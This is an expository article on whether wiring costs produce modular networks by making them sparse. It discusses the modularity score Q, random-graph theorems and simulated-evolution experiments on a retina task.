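# Does sparsity explain why wiring costs make networks modular?

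## The claim that wiring costs produce modules by making networks sparse

A network consists of nodes and the connections between them. In a brain, the nodes are neurons and the connections are synapses. In a gene regulatory network, the nodes are genes, and a connection means that one gene helps switch another on or off. In an artificial neural network, the nodes are simple computing units that pass numbers to one another. All these networks can be modular, which roughly means their nodes fall into groups with many connections inside each group and few between groups. Biological networks are very often modular, and biologists do not agree on why.

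Modular organisms can adapt quickly when conditions change, because a change to one module leaves the others mostly unaffected. But this advantage appears only over many generations, while natural selection acts on the organisms alive now. Selection for adaptability is therefore indirect at best, and in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) doubt that it is strong enough to explain the modularity found in nature.

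Modularity is hard to observe evolving in living things, so most research on the question uses simulated evolution. A program starts with a population of networks, usually random ones, and scores each on some task, such as recognising a pattern. Networks with better scores tend to leave more offspring, which are copies with small random changes (mutations), such as a connection added, removed or changed in strength. The offspring form the next generation, and the process repeats, often thousands of times. If the score depends only on the task (performance-only selection), the resulting networks tend to work well but not to be modular.

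There are several competing explanations of what such simulations lack. One is modularly varying goals. According to the forum post *Evolution of Modularity*, Kashtan and Alon changed the task every 20 generations while reusing its subproblems, and modular circuits evolved. Another is selection against interference between functions. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, 2010) proposes that connections between parts with different jobs do harm, so selection removes them.

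The explanation from wiring costs starts from the fact that a nerve fibre takes material to build and energy to run, and that a long one delays the signal. It doesn't require a changing task or any particular harmful connection. In a simulation, a connection cost is a penalty on the number of a network's connections or on their total length. Experimenters usually add it as a second objective beside performance. One network then beats another if it is no worse on either objective and better on at least one. If two networks do the task equally well, the one with the lower connection cost wins, but a low connection cost doesn't let a network that fails at the task beat one that succeeds.

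The idea that wiring costs might produce modules as a side effect is an old one in neuroscience, and Clune and colleagues trace it to Ramón y Cajal in 1899. They were the first to test it in simulated evolution, where networks that evolved under a cost became more modular than those that evolved without one. The modularity–sparsity hypothesis is that the cost makes networks sparse, and sparsity makes them modular. *Modularity and Sparsity*, a study of swimming robots, gave the hypothesis its name.

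### Density, sparsity and the modularity score

Density is the share of possible connections that are present, and sparsity is one minus density. Six nodes form 15 pairs, so a six-node network can have at most 15 connections (ignoring direction and connections from a node to itself). Two triangles joined by a single connection form a six-node network with seven connections, so its density is 7/15, or about 0.47, and its sparsity is about 0.53. A complete network, with every pair connected, has density 1 and sparsity 0.

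Measuring modularity takes more care. Counting the connections between groups will not do, because a network with few connections has few between any two groups, whatever its structure. What matters, as Newman argued in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, is whether there are fewer than chance would produce. The standard score, Q, which Newman and Girvan introduced in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, builds that comparison in. It is the share of connections that fall inside groups, minus the share expected by chance given each node's number of connections:

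Q = Σ [ l/m − (d/2m)² ]

The sum runs over the groups. For each group, l is the number of connections with both ends inside it, and m is the number of connections in the whole network. The letter d stands for the group's total degree, which is what one gets by counting the connections at each node of the group and adding up the counts. (A connection inside the group therefore counts twice, once at each end.)

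The squared term is the fraction of connections expected to fall within the group by chance. Cutting every connection in half would leave 2m loose ends, d of them in the group. If these ends are rejoined at random, the probability that a connection has both ends in the group is about (d/2m)².

For the two joined triangles, with each triangle as a group, m is 7 and each group has l = 3. Two nodes of each triangle have two connections and the third has three, so d = 7. Each group contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², so Q = 6/7 − 1/2, or about 0.36. If the complete six-node network is split into two triangles, each group still has three internal connections, but m and d are both 15, so Q = 6/15 − 1/2 = −0.1. The triangles are no longer modules because their nodes are just as densely connected to the rest of the network as to each other.

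Q depends on how a network is divided into groups as well as on the network itself. If the two nodes at the ends of the bridge between the joined triangles switch groups, each group holds two nodes from one triangle and one from the other. Only two of the seven connections then fall inside groups, and Q drops to 2/7 − 1/2, about −0.21. Most studies therefore report optimised Q, the highest value that an algorithm finds over all ways of dividing the network. Optimised Q never needs to be negative, because putting every node into one group gives zero. The alternative is fixed-partition Q, the value for one division that the researcher chose beforehand, for instance based on the task.

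Q cannot exceed 1 − 1/k for a division into k groups, or 0.5 for two groups, so a score of 0.36 is about 70% of the two-group limit. In *Resolution limit in community detection*, Fortunato and Barthélemy say that a Q above 0.3 to 0.4 usually reflects real modules. They also warn that a score means little without a comparison to random networks of the same size, some of which score very high by chance. Much of the dispute about sparsity depends on this comparison.

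### From cost to modules

The argument's first step is that when selection penalizes wiring, connections that don't improve performance tend to disappear over generations, so networks become sparser.

Modular networks make up a larger share of sparse networks than of dense ones, partly because groups have room for only a limited number of internal connections. If six nodes form two groups of three, only six of the 15 possible connections lie inside the groups, and any further connection has to cross between them. A network with m connections, where m is at least six, can therefore have a modularity score of at most 6/m − 1/2 for such a division. That maximum is 0.36 at seven connections, 0.17 at nine and zero at twelve.

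Sparse networks can be modular, but they don't have to be. For example, a star in which one node connects to each of five others has only five connections, fewer than the joined triangles. Yet its optimised Q is zero, because every division into more than one group scores below zero. So the premise has to be that a larger proportion of sparse networks than of dense ones are modular. Clune and colleagues report some support for this. They found that randomly generated networks with lower wiring costs tended to be more modular, regardless of performance.

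If the search also finds modular solutions about as often as they occur in the region it searches, a population that the wiring cost has driven toward sparse networks will find them more often than one that stayed among dense networks. This would happen even though nothing rewards modularity itself.

This argument makes two questionable assumptions. The first is that the counting holds among networks that perform the task, which are a tiny and probably unrepresentative fraction of all networks. This can fail completely. Bernatskiy and Bongard (2017), in *Choice of robot morphology can prohibit modular control and disrupt evolution*, constructed a robot for which no controller made of separate, unconnected modules can solve the task. The second assumption is that evolution samples solutions roughly in proportion to their number, and there is no general reason why it should. A lineage moves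 by small mutations from one working network to a similar one, so a rare kind of solution may be easier to reach from the population's current networks than a common kind.

### Statistics, search and function

People who say that sparsity explains modularity may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often gets quoted as evidence for another.

The statistical claim is that sparse networks score higher on Q than dense ones. It applies to networks in general, evolved or not, so one can check it by generating networks at random. Even if it is true, evolution might never produce sparse networks, and a high score might not correspond to anything the network does.

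The search claim is that a connection cost moves an evolving population into the sparse region, and that this move raises modularity. This causal claim could be false even if the statistical claim is true, since the population might move to a part of the sparse region where modular networks are no more common than elsewhere. Something like this seems to happen in *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026), which evolved reservoirs, recurrent networks in which only the output connections learn, to forecast a chaotic system. Selection for accurate forecasts sharply reduced connection cost, although low cost was not explicitly rewarded. Modularity settled into a narrow intermediate band, and connection cost fell within that band, so networks could have lower connection costs without being more modular.

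The claim that most people care about is the functional one, that a network's modules match the separate subproblems of its task. This match is called functional modularity. Structural modularity is modularity in the pattern of connections, whatever the parts do. Q measures only structural modularity, so detecting functional modularity requires a test of what the parts do. For example, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, silence all of a network's weights except those that matter most for one task, then check whether the network can still do that task and has got worse at the others.

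The gap between the two kinds can be wide. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, trained networks made of two densely connected halves and varied the number of connections between the halves. Each half received its own handwritten digit. The network had to output one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if not. The halves need to exchange only one bit (odd or even) to do this, so each could in principle specialise in recognising its own digit.

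With about 18 per cent of the possible cross-connections present, dividing the network into halves gave a Q of 0.35, almost exactly the score of the two joined triangles, but the halves showed little or no specialisation. On two of the three measures that Béna and Goodman used, specialisation began to rise only when Q passed 0.49, close to the design's maximum of 0.5. On the third it rose earlier but stayed modest until Q was around 0.4. Specialisation did increase with structural modularity, but a network could have a Q that most people who study networks would accept as modular and still have almost no division of labour. In a later study of similar networks, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) found that specialisation emerged only when the features of the environment were themselves meaningfully separable, a condition that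 sparse wiring cannot create.

Modular networks in these experiments often adapt faster, but they also have fewer connections, so evolution has a smaller space to search. Bernatskiy and Bongard (2018), in *Evolving morphology automatically reformulates the problem of designing modular control*, note that this smaller space could account for the speed by itself. *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, which reports related experiments with connection costs, also acknowledges that sparsity may explain some or even all of the gain in adaptability. Fast adaptation is therefore poor evidence that a network's modules are functional ones.

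### Comparisons that would decide between them

Evolving networks on the same task with and without a cost tests whether the cost affects modularity. If modularity does not rise, that is evidence against the search claim. If it does rise, sparsity could be the reason, because a cost changes density and modularity together. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* studied networks that learn during their lifetimes. The median network had 35.5 connections with a cost and 82 without, and sparser networks were also more modular. The paper's interpretation is that pressure for sparsity and pressure for function jointly cause modularity. That is plausible, but the statistical claim alone would also predict a correlation between sparsity and Q.

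Measuring how much sparsity contributes to modularity requires holding density fixed. Researchers usually do this by shuffling an evolved network's connections many times, keeping the total number and the number at each node, and comparing the network's Q with that of the shuffled copies. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* (Espinosa-Soto, 2018) relies on this comparison. Normalised modularity expresses the difference in standard deviations. If the evolved network's Q is no higher than that of its shuffled copies, its sparsity and the spread of connections over its nodes are enough to explain it. If its Q is higher, something else has contributed.

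That something else might be the task, but it might also be the mutation rules, or where the inputs and outputs are placed when the cost of a connection depends on its length. Testing whether it is the task requires comparing networks of the same density that evolved on different tasks, one decomposable and one not. A network can solve a decomposable task by solving separate subproblems and combining the answers. Clune and colleagues ran a version of this comparison with the same cost on both tasks, and found that the cost raised modularity on both, but less on the task that does not decompose. Equal cost does not guarantee equal density, however, so the difference might be partly due to sparsity.

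Even at equal density, a higher optimised Q on the decomposable task would show only that the task affects the wiring. Testing the functional claim also requires calculating Q for the division that puts the nodes serving one subproblem in one group and the nodes serving the other in a second. A network can have a high optimised Q but a low Q for this division, in which case its modules don't match the subproblems.

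## Random graphs: why fewer connections mean a higher modularity score

The natural test of the statistical claim is to use random graphs, which are networks wired at random. The standard kind, the Erdős–Rényi graph, connects each pair of nodes with the same probability p, independently of every other pair, so nothing in its construction favours groups. Q is therefore roughly zero for a division chosen in advance, but it can be far above zero when the division is chosen to maximise it. This optimised Q tends to be higher when there are fewer connections.

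### Choosing the division after seeing the network

The two joined triangles of the previous section have six nodes and seven connections. There are 54 ways to wire these nodes so that each keeps its number of connections, excluding doubled connections and connections from a node to itself. Q averages about −0.10 over the 54 wirings for the division into the original triangles. Optimised Q averages 0.18 and is at least 0.12 for every wiring. Yet two-thirds of these networks are a ring of six nodes with one extra connection across it, which hardly anyone would call modular. They score well because optimised Q uses whichever division gives each wiring its highest score.

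McDiarmid and Skerman (2025), in *Modularity and random graphs*, show that dividing any network at random gives a negative Q on average. If each node goes into one of k groups at random, a connection has a 1/k chance of falling inside a group, while the term that Q subtracts to account for chance is at least 1/k. The best division of almost any network scores higher than a random division, so doing so is poor evidence of structure.

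The number of possible divisions also grows very fast with the number of nodes. Ten nodes can already be divided in 115,975 ways. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, 2004) uses this to explain why random graphs score high. One of its examples has 200 nodes and p = 0.02, which makes about 400 connections. Dividing the nodes at random into seven equal groups puts about 8 connections inside each group. But there are so many ways to form seven groups that one of them typically has about 36 connections inside each group. That division puts 63% of the connections inside groups, compared with the 14% expected by chance, so its Q is about 0.49, well above the 0.3 to 0.4 usually taken as a sign of real modules.

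### Why chance clusters stand out when connections are few

Suppose someone splits the nodes into two equal halves before seeing the network. Each connection then has about a 50% chance of joining two nodes in the same half, like a coin toss landing heads. Ten tosses give seven or more heads about 17% of the time, but a thousand tosses almost never give 700 or more. With m connections, the share that falls inside the halves has a standard deviation of about 1/(2√m). For equal halves, Q is this share minus one half, so Q has the same standard deviation.

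The best division comes from the far end of this distribution. A network of n nodes has very roughly 2ⁿ divisions into halves, and the largest of N draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying the two gives

Q ≈ √(2n ln 2) × 1/(2√m) = √(ln 2 / c) ≈ 0.83/√c

where c = 2m/n is the average degree, meaning the average number of connections per node. The calculation is crude, because it treats the divisions as independent draws, although two divisions that differ by a single node have nearly the same score. Still, it comes close. Rybarczyk and Sulkowska (2025), in *New bounds on the modularity of G(n, p)*, used an earlier result on halving random graphs to show that optimised Q is at least about 0.763/√c when c is large.

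At the sparse extreme, no two connections share a node. If each connected pair is its own group, then every group has one internal connection and a total degree of two. It contributes 1/m − (2/2m)², or 1/m − 1/m², and the m groups together give

Q = 1 − 1/m

Three separate connections among six nodes therefore score 0.67, almost twice as much as the joined triangles, and ten separate connections score 0.9. McDiarmid and Skerman (2018) point out in *Modularity of Erdős-Rényi random graphs* that no network with m connections can score higher than one whose m connections are all separate. They also prove that the connections in a random graph with n nodes are almost always separate when m is much smaller than √n. For example, with ten connections placed at random among 10,000 nodes, the probability that any two share a node is below 2%. So a network can get a near-perfect modularity score with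 "modules" of two nodes each.

### From estimates to theorems

To estimate Q for ordinary random graphs, Guimerà and colleagues assumed that the best division has groups of equal size. They then calculated how many internal connections such groups can have before one no longer expects any division of that quality to exist. Solving this numerically, and fitting a simple expression to the results, they arrived at

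Q ≈ (1 − 2/√n) × (2/c)^(2/3)

The expression agreed well with their simulations of graphs that were sparse but still mostly connected.

In 2006, Reichardt and Bornholdt, in *When are networks truly modular?*, took a route through physics. They showed that finding the best division is mathematically the same problem as finding the lowest-energy state of a spin glass, a magnet whose atoms pull one another in conflicting directions. Physicists had already calculated how few connections one has to cut to split a random graph into equal parts. With those results, the best number of parts is five, and

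Q ≈ 0.97 × √((1 − p)/c)

For a graph of 128 nodes the two formulas give these values:

| Connections | Density | Average degree | Q, 2006 formula | Q, 2004 formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.03 | 4 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 1,024 | 0.13 | 16 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 4,096 | 0.50 | 64 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Quadrupling the number of connections at least halves the score. The last row is outside the sparse range that the 2004 formula is meant for. The formulas agree quite well here, but because their exponents differ, their results differ by a factor of two at an average degree of 1,000 in a very large network.

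McDiarmid and Skerman settled which exponent is right. They proved that there are constants a and b such that

a/√c < Q < b/√c

for any p between 1/n and 0.99, with a probability that approaches 1 as the graph grows. This confirms Reichardt and Bornholdt's rate and refutes the 2/3 exponent. The same result holds for graphs with a fixed number of connections placed at random, which is the more useful version for comparing networks of equal density.

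They also described how Q changes as connections accumulate. While the average degree is at most about 1, Q approaches 1 as the graph grows, provided the number of connections also grows. Such a graph consists of many small pieces with no connections between them. If each piece is a group, every connection is internal, and no group is large enough for the chance term to matter. Once the average degree passes 1, a single piece holds a fixed share of all the nodes, and a good division eventually has to split it. Q then settles strictly between 0 and 1 if the average degree stays bounded, and falls to zero if it grows without limit.

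The constant is still not known precisely. Rybarczyk and Sulkowska proved an upper bound of 3.06/√c for graphs whose average degree c is small compared with n, and McDiarmid and Skerman give a lower bound of 0.668/√c for any fixed average degree above 1. At an average degree of 16, Q can therefore be anywhere between 0.17 and 0.77. Below an average degree of about 9, the upper bound exceeds 1 and is useless. The 1/√c rate is thus proven, but the factor of 0.97 is still a physicists' estimate that lies within the proven range.

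For dense networks, the result is exact and holds for small networks too. McDiarmid and Skerman report that a network of n nodes has an optimised Q of zero if it lacks at most n/2 of its possible connections. For six nodes, that means any network with 12 or more of the 15 possible connections. In the previous section, the same limit applied to divisions into two groups of three, and the theorem extends it to every division.

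These results depend on average degree rather than density. By the 2006 formula, a random graph with 10,000 nodes and a density of 0.01 scores about 0.10, while one with 100 nodes and a density of 0.04 scores about 0.48. The larger graph scores much lower despite being sparser, because each of its nodes has about 100 connections instead of 4. In most evolution experiments the number of nodes is fixed, so density and average degree rise and fall together. But when networks differ in size, the sparser one does not necessarily score higher.

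### Ten nodes, with 20 or 50 connections

Most of these theorems are about very large graphs, and many of the networks that people evolve have a few dozen nodes or fewer. Espinosa-Soto checked the effect on networks of ten nodes, generating 3,000 at random with 20 connections and another 3,000 with 50. These connections have a direction, as they do when one gene regulates another, so there are 100 possible ones, counting those from a node to itself. The densities are therefore 0.2 and 0.5. (For directed networks, the chance term in Q multiplies a group's incoming connections by its outgoing ones.)

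Mean optimised Q was 0.278 (standard deviation 0.057) in the sparse networks and 0.135 (standard deviation 0.029) in the dense ones, a ratio of 2.06. The 2006 formula predicts a ratio of exactly 2 for these densities. That formula is for large undirected graphs, so part of the agreement may be luck.

One way to interpret "modular solutions are common" is to call a network modular if its Q is above 0.25, though any threshold is arbitrary. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 69% of the sparse networks pass this threshold, against about 4 in 100,000 of the dense ones. The second figure is an extrapolation, because a sample of 3,000 would probably contain no such network, but the gap is so wide that its exact size hardly matters. A population that drifts from 50 connections to 20, with no preference for any particular wiring, moves from a region where almost no networks pass the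 threshold to one where most do.

However, the argument has to be about the share of networks that are modular, not their absolute number. There are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 connections out of 100, and about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50. Although only 4 in 100,000 of the dense networks pass the threshold, those that do outnumber the sparse networks that pass by roughly 10,000 to one, so most modular networks are not sparse. Sparsity helps a search find modular networks only if something, such as a connection cost, keeps the search among sparse networks.

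### Normalised modularity

Normalised modularity compares a network with shuffled copies of itself. To make a copy, researchers usually pick two connections at random, say from A to B and from C to D, and swap their ends, so that A connects to D and C to B. Many such swaps randomise the wiring without changing how many connections each node has. Espinosa-Soto used this method to make 1,000 copies of each network, then ran the same algorithm on every copy to find its optimised Q. The normalised score is the network's Q minus the copies' mean Q, divided by the standard deviation of the copies' Q values.

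The 54 wirings are all the possible copies of the joined triangles. Their modularity has a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.07, so the original, at 0.36, has a normalised modularity of about 2.4. Six of the 54 wirings, or 11%, are themselves a pair of joined triangles and score just as high, whereas in a normal distribution fewer than 1% of draws would be that far above the mean. In very small networks, a normalised score can therefore make high modularity seem rarer than it is.

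When Espinosa-Soto normalised the scores of the random ten-node networks, the difference between the groups disappeared. The means were 0.008 for the sparse networks and 0.052 for the dense ones, with standard deviations close to 1 in both groups. This was almost inevitable, because a random network is typical of its own rewirings. The result confirms that the correction works, but it doesn't show that sparsity is unimportant, since the correction removes the effect of sparsity whether that effect is spurious or real.

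Normalised scores need some care when the networks differ in density. Modularity varies more among sparse random networks, so the same excess over the mean gives a lower normalised score. With the standard deviations above, a network that scores 0.1 more than the mean is about 1.8 standard deviations above it if it has 20 connections, and about 3.4 if it has 50.

Built-in modules are also harder to detect in sparse networks. Reichardt and Bornholdt considered 128 nodes in four designed groups, with 16 connections per node. If half of each node's connections stay within its group, twice the share expected by chance, the designed division has a Q of 0.25. A random graph of the same density reaches 0.23 by one of their estimates and 0.26 by the other, so the modules are hard to distinguish from chance. In a large network with 100 connections per node, modules can be detected when only 35% of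 the connections stay within the group. A low normalised score is therefore weak evidence that a sparse network has no modules.

The choice of algorithm matters too, because no practical algorithm is sure to find the best division. *The stochastic block model has the overlap graph property for modularity* (Bhamidi, Gamarnik and colleagues, 2026) proved that searches that move one node at a time can get stuck even when a network has three or more clear groups. With four equal groups and hardly any connections between them, the correct division scores about 0.75, and a division that merges two of the groups scores about 0.63. To get from the merged division to the correct one, such a search has to pass through divisions that score no more than about 0.58. Popular algorithms add larger moves to escape such traps. Scoring the network and its copies with the same algorithm removes some of this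 error, but perhaps not all, because the copies have no built-in groups for the algorithm to miss.

One also has to decide what the copies should preserve. McDiarmid and Skerman propose that, at a minimum, a division should count as significant only if it scores higher than is typical for an Erdős–Rényi graph of the same density. Copies that preserve each node's number of connections set a stricter standard in one respect, because they keep any hubs the network has. If a task or a connection cost produced those hubs, the comparison attributes their effect on modularity to chance.

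### Divisions fixed in advance

Optimised Q rises with sparsity partly because the division is chosen to fit each network's wiring. Espinosa-Soto also scored the same random networks using one arbitrary division for all of them. With this fixed division, mean Q was −0.002 with 20 connections and 0.0004 with 50, so on average density made no difference.

The spread did change, with a standard deviation of 0.101 in the sparse networks and 0.050 in the dense ones. Simple counting explains the difference. If the division is into two groups of five, half of the 100 possible connections lie inside the groups. Drawing 20 connections at random from the 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.100 for the share that falls inside, and drawing 50 gives 0.050. When Espinosa-Soto normalised these scores as well, the two distributions again became practically identical.

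The wider spread still supports a weaker version of the "common solutions" argument. Under the same normal approximation, about 6 in 1,000 of the sparse networks have a fixed-partition Q above 0.25, against about 3 in 10 million of the dense ones. Networks that happen to match a given division are therefore thousands of times more common among sparse networks. But sparsity also increases, to the same extent, the share of networks with a Q below −0.25, in which most connections run between the groups.

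The drop from 69% to 0.6% matters for the functional claim because most of the sparse networks are modular around some division, but very few are modular around any particular one. If a task has two subproblems, sparsity alone will often give a network modules, but those modules will rarely separate the subproblems.

### Artefact or real separability

The link between sparsity and modularity may be partly an artefact of the measure. Suppose 100 nodes form a ring, each connected to its two neighbours. If the ring is cut into ten arcs of ten nodes, 90 of the 100 connections are internal and Q is 0.8. But every node occupies the same position in the ring as every other. Sliding all the boundaries along by one node gives a different division with the same score, so there is no fact about which nodes belong together. In a case like this, Q measures how easily a network can be divided by cutting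 few connections, and a high score is little evidence that the network has distinct parts.

The other reading is that sparse networks really are easy to split, whether or not anyone calculates Q. Percus, Istrate and colleagues (2008), in *The Peculiar Phase Structure of Random Graph Bisection*, studied how many connections one has to cut to split a random graph into two equal halves. Below an average degree of 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, one can almost always split the graph without cutting any connections, because no connected piece contains more than half of the nodes. Above that point, the number of cuts needed grows in proportion to the size of the graph.

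Guimerà and colleagues attributed the high scores of random graphs to chance fluctuations in where the connections fall. Agdur, Kamčev and Skerman (2023), in *Universal lower bound for community structure of sparse graphs*, proved that such fluctuations are not necessary. They showed that optimised Q is at least a constant divided by √c in any large network, random or not, if its average degree c is small compared with the number of nodes and its connections are spread reasonably evenly among them. The main exception is a network in which a small minority of nodes holds at least half of all the connection ends. The star from the previous section is an example, since its hub holds exactly half of them and its Q is zero. Apart from such cases, no large sparse network can score much lower than a random one, so the link between sparsity and high modularity is hard to dismiss as an accident of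 random wiring.

A connection cost removes connections from an existing network rather than generating a new one, and McDiarmid and Skerman report two theorems about removing connections at random. If enough connections are left in total, optimised Q is very unlikely to fall by more than a small amount. If the average degree remains high, optimised Q is unlikely to change much in either direction. So random pruning can make a network more modular, but large gains come only when nodes have few connections left on average. It is unclear how far this applies to evolution, because selection tends to remove connections the network can do without, which are not a random sample.

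Which reading matters depends on the question. Having few connections between parts helps keep damage or change in one part from spreading, even if a random network would have equally few. The search claim also requires only this kind of separability. But if a random network would have equally few connections between parts, a rise in raw Q is not evidence that anything besides sparsity caused it. This applies to the correlation between low cost and modularity that Clune and colleagues found among random networks.

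Random graphs cannot show whether the same proportions hold among networks that perform a task. Requiring a task rules out some of the networks with the highest modularity scores. For example, six nodes connected in three separate pairs have a Q of 0.67, but no node can combine signals from two others.

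## The retina task: evolving networks with and without a wiring cost

Clune and colleagues tested the wiring-cost idea on networks that have to perform a task, and the dispute about sparsity goes back to their experiment. They took the task from Kashtan and Alon's work on changing goals. A network receives input from an artificial retina of eight pixels, four on each side, and has to detect whether there is an object on both sides.

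### The task and the cost

Each half of the retina can show 16 patterns of black and white pixels, eight of which count as objects, according to *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (Ellefsen, Huizinga and Torresen, 2019), which later used the same set-up. The task is decomposable because a network can look for an object on each side separately and then combine the two answers, but it doesn't have to work that way. Both sides contain an object in 8 × 8 = 64 of the 256 possible images, so a network that always answers "no" is right 75% of the time.

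The networks have eight inputs, three hidden layers with at most eight, four and two nodes, and one output. Connections run only from one layer to the next, so a network can have at most 64 + 32 + 8 + 2 = 106. Each connection has a strength of −2, −1, 1 or 2. A node adds up the signals it receives, weighted by these strengths, and its output switches sharply from −1 to 1 when the sum passes a threshold.

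Networks that do this well are extremely rare. Clune and colleagues generated more than two billion networks at random, and none came close to a perfect score. They report that the best one classified 62 of the 256 images correctly, but 62 is probably the number it got wrong, since always answering "no" gets 192 right.

Each run evolved a population of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations. Fifty runs had a connection cost and 50 did not. An offspring had a 20% chance of gaining a connection and a 20% chance of losing one, and its connection strengths and thresholds could also change. The cost was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. The inputs and output had fixed positions, and the program placed the hidden nodes where they made this sum smallest.

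Performance counted every time the program compared two networks, but the cost counted in only 25% of comparisons, chosen at random. Clune and colleagues did this because they assumed that selection acts more strongly on performance than on wiring. The exact percentage made little difference. On this task, the cost raised modularity at every setting they tried, from 10% to 100%.

They calculated the optimised Q of the best-performing network at the end of each run. The median was 0.42 with the wiring cost and 0.18 without it. Results varied much more with the cost, where the 95% confidence interval for the median was 0.25 to 0.45, compared with 0.16 to 0.19 without it. Networks evolved with the cost also had fewer connections, so sparsity is an obvious possible cause of their higher Q.

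### A map of cost and modularity

To find out why the cost had this effect, Clune and colleagues searched for the best-performing network at every combination of cost and modularity. Their search algorithm favored networks that did the task well and whose cost and modularity were far from those of networks it had already found. They merged the results of 30 runs into a map with cost on one axis and modularity on the other, where each point shows the performance of the best network found there.

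Perfect networks appeared throughout the map, including at high cost and low modularity. This helps explain why performance-only selection does not produce modules. Once a population has found a perfect non-modular network, no change can improve its performance. But below a cost of about 125, perfect networks with lower costs tended to be more modular, and those with the lowest costs were highly modular.

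This threshold doesn't correspond to any particular number of connections, because the wiring cost uses squared lengths. One connection three units long adds as much to the cost as nine connections one unit long. The threshold does suggest that a network must lose a lot of wiring before modularity rises. Removing some wiring from a network with a high wiring cost may have no effect on its modularity.

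Clune and colleagues also tracked the evolving populations on these two axes. With the wiring cost, populations moved over the generations from the high-cost, non-modular region towards low-cost, modular networks. Many of these runs ended among the lowest-cost networks with perfect performance, while none of the performance-only runs did. When Ellefsen and colleagues repeated the performance-only condition, networks tended to become very dense, with all eight inputs in one module.

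This is good evidence for the search claim, but weaker evidence that the population finds modular networks there because they are common. The map shows only the best network at each point, not how many working networks there are of each kind. It is also consistent with a different mechanism. If the working networks with the least wiring are all modular, a population that keeps cutting its wiring will end up with modules even if most sparse working networks have none. Modules would then evolve because non-modular networks cannot work with as little wiring, and the proportion of sparse working networks that are modular would hardly matter.

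The map seems fairly reliable. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, say that the 30 runs behind it varied a great deal and that many found no good networks in large regions, which is why the results had to be merged. They then searched the same space with a newer algorithm that divides the map into 512 × 512 cells, keeps the best network found in each cell, and repeatedly mutates networks from randomly chosen cells. A single run produced a map similar to the merged one. Still, a good network may exist at points where either algorithm found none.

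Clune and colleagues had found that random networks with lower wiring costs were more modular. *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy* repeated this test on slightly smaller layered networks. It generated 20,000 random networks for each possible number of connections, from 11 to 58, using only networks in which every input has a path to the output. This condition excludes wirings that score high on modularity but are useless, such as separate pairs of nodes. The networks with lower wiring costs were still more modular.

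The same paper shows that low cost does not make modularity unavoidable. In one condition of its main task, a logic problem with nested subproblems, networks were selected for good performance, low cost and low modularity. They ended up about as non-modular as networks that evolved for performance alone (p = 0.23). So non-modular networks can do well under a wiring cost, and evolution can find them when low modularity is rewarded. However, selecting for low modularity may have kept the networks' costs higher than they would otherwise have been, so modularity may still be unavoidable at the very lowest costs.

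### Fewer connections or shorter ones

A cost on length removes connections and also favours short connections over long ones. Short connections might create modules by themselves, since they link nodes to their neighbours, and in that case sparsity would explain less of the modularity. Clune and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a cost on only the number of connections, so the positions of the nodes did not affect the cost.

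| | Median optimised Q | Runs with left and right inputs in different modules | Runs with one node that solves the left half and one that solves the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance only | 0.18 | 0% | 0% |
| Cost on number | 0.36 | 52% | 10% |
| Cost on length | 0.42 | 56% | 39% |

The difference in Q between the two costs was not statistically significant (p = 0.15), though with 50 runs each, the experiment could have missed a real difference of this size. But even if we take the medians at face value, the cost on number produced three-quarters of the increase that the cost on length did, so most of the effect doesn't depend on length.

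In another control, they kept the cost on length but shuffled the positions of the inputs at the start of each run, so that pixels from the same half of the retina were no longer next to each other. Median Q was 0.35, again not significantly different from the result with the normal layout. So the retina's layout in two halves is not the only reason modules evolve.

Adding any second objective might also change how the population searches, because it gives networks another way to survive. To check this, Clune and colleagues gave each network a random number in place of its cost and selected for high numbers. Networks evolved under either connection cost performed better and were significantly more modular than the networks given random numbers.

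Clune and colleagues also tried to make networks sparse without a wiring cost, by changing the mutation rates so that losing a connection was up to ten times as likely as gaining one. Modularity did not increase, but they report that the number of connections did not fall either. The test therefore leaves open whether sparsity without a cost would have made the networks modular.

Together, these controls make it likely that modularity rises because of the pressure to have fewer connections. But none of them compares networks of equal density, so they cannot show whether the evolved networks are more modular than other networks with equally few connections.

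### A task that needs all eight pixels at once

Livingston, Bernatskiy and colleagues (2017), who studied the swimming robots, took the experiment to suggest that the correlation between sparsity and modularity is the main cause of modules. Clune and colleagues gave a slightly different explanation in their press materials, saying that evolution produces modules because modular designs have fewer and shorter connections. If modularity simply follows from sparsity, a wiring cost should raise it on any task, whereas if modules are a way to do certain tasks with less wiring, the cost should produce them mainly where a task has parts that a network can handle separately.

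In Clune and colleagues' other retina task, the network had to detect whether any four pixels were black, which requires information from all eight inputs and does not split into left and right subproblems. The wiring cost raised modularity here too (p = 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁸). Since there were no subproblems for the modules to match, this is some of the best evidence in the experiment for sparsity as a cause. But the networks were less modular than those that evolved under the same cost on the original task (p = 0.0011), so the task seems to matter too.

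However, the two sets of networks may not have been equally sparse, and Clune and colleagues don't report how many connections the networks for the four-pixel task had. If that task requires more connections, it might affect modularity only by limiting how sparse a working network can be. They have published their data and code, so someone should be able to count the connections and compare each network with shuffled copies of itself.

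A task can also affect modularity without changing density much. Suppose a single hidden node counts the black pixels by itself. It must receive all eight inputs, and three more connections carry its result through the remaining layers to the output. This network has 11 connections, the fewest that can link every input to the output, but its optimised Q is only 0.26 because most of its connections meet at one node.

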